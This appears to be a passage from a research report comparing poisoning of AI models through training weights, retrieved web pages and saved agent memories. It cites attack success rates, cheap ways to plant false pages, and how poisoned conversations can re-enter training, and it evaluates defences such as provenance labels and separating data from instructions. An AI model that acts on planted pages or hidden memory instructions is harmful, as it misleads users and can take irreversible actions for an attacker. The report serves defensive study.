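*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that several kinds of memory poisoning succeeded about 50% of the time on average against two agents. The attacks worked better on agents that read and wrote memories more readily. Defences designed for prompt injection gave only partial protection, and the systems retrieved stored memories without checking where they came from.

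### Poison in the weights and poison in the context

The table compares poison in a model's weights with the two main ways it can persist outside them.

| | In the weights | In a retrieved page | In a saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users it can reach | Everyone who uses the model, although a backdoor needs its trigger | Anyone whose question retrieves the page | Usually one user, or a group that shares a memory |
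| How long it lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model; some backdoors survive clean post-training | Until someone removes, corrects or blocks the page | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Whether people can inspect it | Only indirectly, by testing the model | Yes, if the system shows or records its sources | Yes, if the system lets people see its memories |
| How to remove it | Retrain, or fine-tune against the behaviour if it is known | Delete the page or block the source | Delete the entry and the document that caused it |
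| How much an attacker needs | About 250 documents for a simple backdoor, and probably far more for complex behaviour | Sometimes one page | Sometimes one document |

Poison in the context usually does less harm than poison in the weights if someone notices it quickly. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a model about a certain product. A planted page that affects 31% of the answers for a week would affect about 2,200 answers. Poison in the weights that affects only 3% of the answers for a year would affect about 11,000. The page would have to stay up for about five weeks to affect as many. The 31% comes from subjects with little honest coverage, so a page about a well-known product would probably affect a smaller share.

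A backdoor in an agent is worse than this comparison suggests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attacker can replace the program that the planted command downloads at any time, so one successful poisoning could serve new purposes for as long as people use the model.

In some cases, poison in the context can still do more damage than poison in the weights. Deleting a poisoned page does not recover money already sent or files an agent has already uploaded. Poisoned context is also much quicker and cheaper to plant. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise an invented research topic, and one AI search service cited the firm's posts within an hour. An attacker who wants to influence one company next week would probably choose the context, while one who wants lasting, hidden access to many users would have more reason to try the weights.

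Keeping the weights clean and supplying new information through the context therefore seems a good tradeoff when the developer records what the model reads and can remove it quickly. It is a much worse tradeoff when the model is an agent that reads arbitrary web pages, saves its own memories and can take irreversible actions without approval.

### Whether clean training helps or hurts

Clean training protects against backdoors that text in the context would otherwise activate, as seen in the command-line agents trained without poison. If clean training also teaches a model accurate information, it may help the model detect pages that contradict that information.

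A model that has read few scams, forgeries or examples of propaganda may be worse at recognising them. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that a toxicity-filtered model was easier to sway with examples of harmful compliance. This finding is a reason for concern, but the study involved small models and toxic text, and did not test false pages or hidden instructions.

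The experiments on filtered and synthetic training data described earlier do not answer the question because they measured other things. Researchers could test it directly by training two models that differed only in whether their pretraining data included text about fraud, propaganda and prompt injection. They would post-train both models identically, then test them on the same planted pages and hidden instructions. They would also have to measure how often each model rejected true but surprising news, because a model that rejected everything would score well on the attacks.

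A developer may be able to teach a model to recognise manipulation without relying on examples from the web. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that Claude's relative resistance to harmful agent memories may come from its safety training. Post-training could also include examples of manipulation, each with a clear explanation of what is wrong with it. Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems rejecting a bad option worked in a similar way, but they concerned the model's own conduct, and recognising someone else's deception may be a different skill.

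The size of a clean corpus may matter as much as its purity. A model trained on a narrow set of sources has to look up more subjects and has learned fewer facts that could help it detect a false page. The SYNTH mixture model often declined to answer questions on unfamiliar subjects. Declining is safe, but if the system then searches the web, its answer depends on what the search finds.

### How context gets back into the weights

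Poison in the context can reach the weights if a developer trains on the model's conversations. Suppose a user asks about Marlow pencils, and the model reads a planted page and recommends them. If the developer includes that conversation in post-training, the next model learns the recommendation as an example of a good answer. The false claim then bypasses every filter on web data, and the developer's own model may be recorded as its source.

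A few thousand conversations might produce enough false answers to poison a model trained on them. In tests by Liu, Hong and colleagues, 7.5% of all answers about the planted subjects repeated a planted detail. At that rate, about 3,300 conversations on one subject would produce 250 such answers, the number of documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor. A false claim might need more, and correct answers to the same question could outweigh the false ones.

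Saved memories could have a less visible effect. A false memory that the user loves a certain brand might leave traces in answers on other subjects, much as the instruction to love cats affected lists of numbers in the experiments on subliminal learning. The risk would be greatest if the developer trained its next model from the same starting weights. One user's memory would affect only a tiny share of the conversations, so clean answers would probably dilute the effect, but a page that influenced thousands of users would be more worrying.

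Agents can also spread poison outside the developer's records. An agent might repeat a false claim in a report, a code comment or an online encyclopedia, and the next web crawl could collect it. Users can also spread the claim by publishing the answers they receive. A corpus frozen before the claim appeared won't contain it, but any later addition could introduce it.

The surest way to break the loop is to leave conversations, memories and agent outputs out of the training data. A developer who uses them to find mistakes and improve the model would lose that source of information. A compromise would be to keep only the users' questions and have the model answer them again from vetted documents, with search and memory turned off. Questions can contain pasted text, so the developer would have to remove or check that too.

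A developer could also store each conversation with a record of every page and memory that was in the model's context. If a page later proved false, the developer could find and remove every answer that might depend on it. This would probably work better than inspecting the answers alone, which did little to stop Phantom Transfer.

### Controlling what the model reads and trusts

An allowlist limits retrieval to approved sources. It works well when an official source exists, as with a new tenancy law, but approving whole websites can be less safe than it seems. Liu, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of the ten websites each AI search service cited most. Of 22 publishing sites they tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. A useful allowlist would therefore have to approve particular publishers or accounts on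 such sites. It would also exclude some honest reports that appear first on a small website or an unfamiliar account.

A digital signature can show that an approved publisher wrote a document. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a word of the tenancy law, the check fails. Signatures protect a document store against tampering and make an allowlist harder to evade. They do not show that the publisher is honest or correct, since the Reddit users who posted about Trump could also have signed their posts.

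A similar record of origin could protect saved memories. The system could label each entry with its source message or document, and save preferences only when the user states them directly. An assistant could still remember facts from a document, but would treat them as claims from that document. This should prevent many false memories about users, but it would miss some real preferences that appear only in their files.

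Separating data from instructions has the best experimental support. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, requests to continue harmful examples produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message told Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests were misaligned. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the researchers did not optimise the attack to overcome the message.

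Results for hidden memory instructions were less consistent. Pulipaka and colleagues marked documents as untrusted and told the models not to form memories from them. Against an attack adapted to this defence, Claude and Gemini saved false memories about users at most 0.2% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so 26.4% of the time and DeepSeek 56.4%. Enforcing the separation in software would be safer than asking the model to maintain it. For example, the system could block all memory writing while an untrusted document is in the context. Even perfect separation would not help with a false fact, because the model is supposed to read it as data.

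Checking whether several sources agree addresses false facts. One method reviewed by Pathmanathan and colleagues has the model answer from each retrieved document separately, then combines the answers. A single false page would not change the combined answer if most of the other pages were accurate and each contained enough information to answer the question. Individual pages often lack that information, and running the model once per document takes a lot of compute.

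The sources also have to be independent. Liu, Hong and colleagues spent $14 on 13 posts on five websites, all repeating the same invention. The planted pages that misled Kimi K3 also supported one another. Several pages can also repeat the same error without an attack. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes being caught in an "AI-fueled feedback loop" that involved a real company's fictional website.

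A system could group pages by author, original source and publication date, and count each group once. It could also require stronger agreement before an agent spends money or changes a file than before it answers a casual question. A fact that is only hours old may have just one honest source. The model's answer can then include that source and a note that no other source confirms it.
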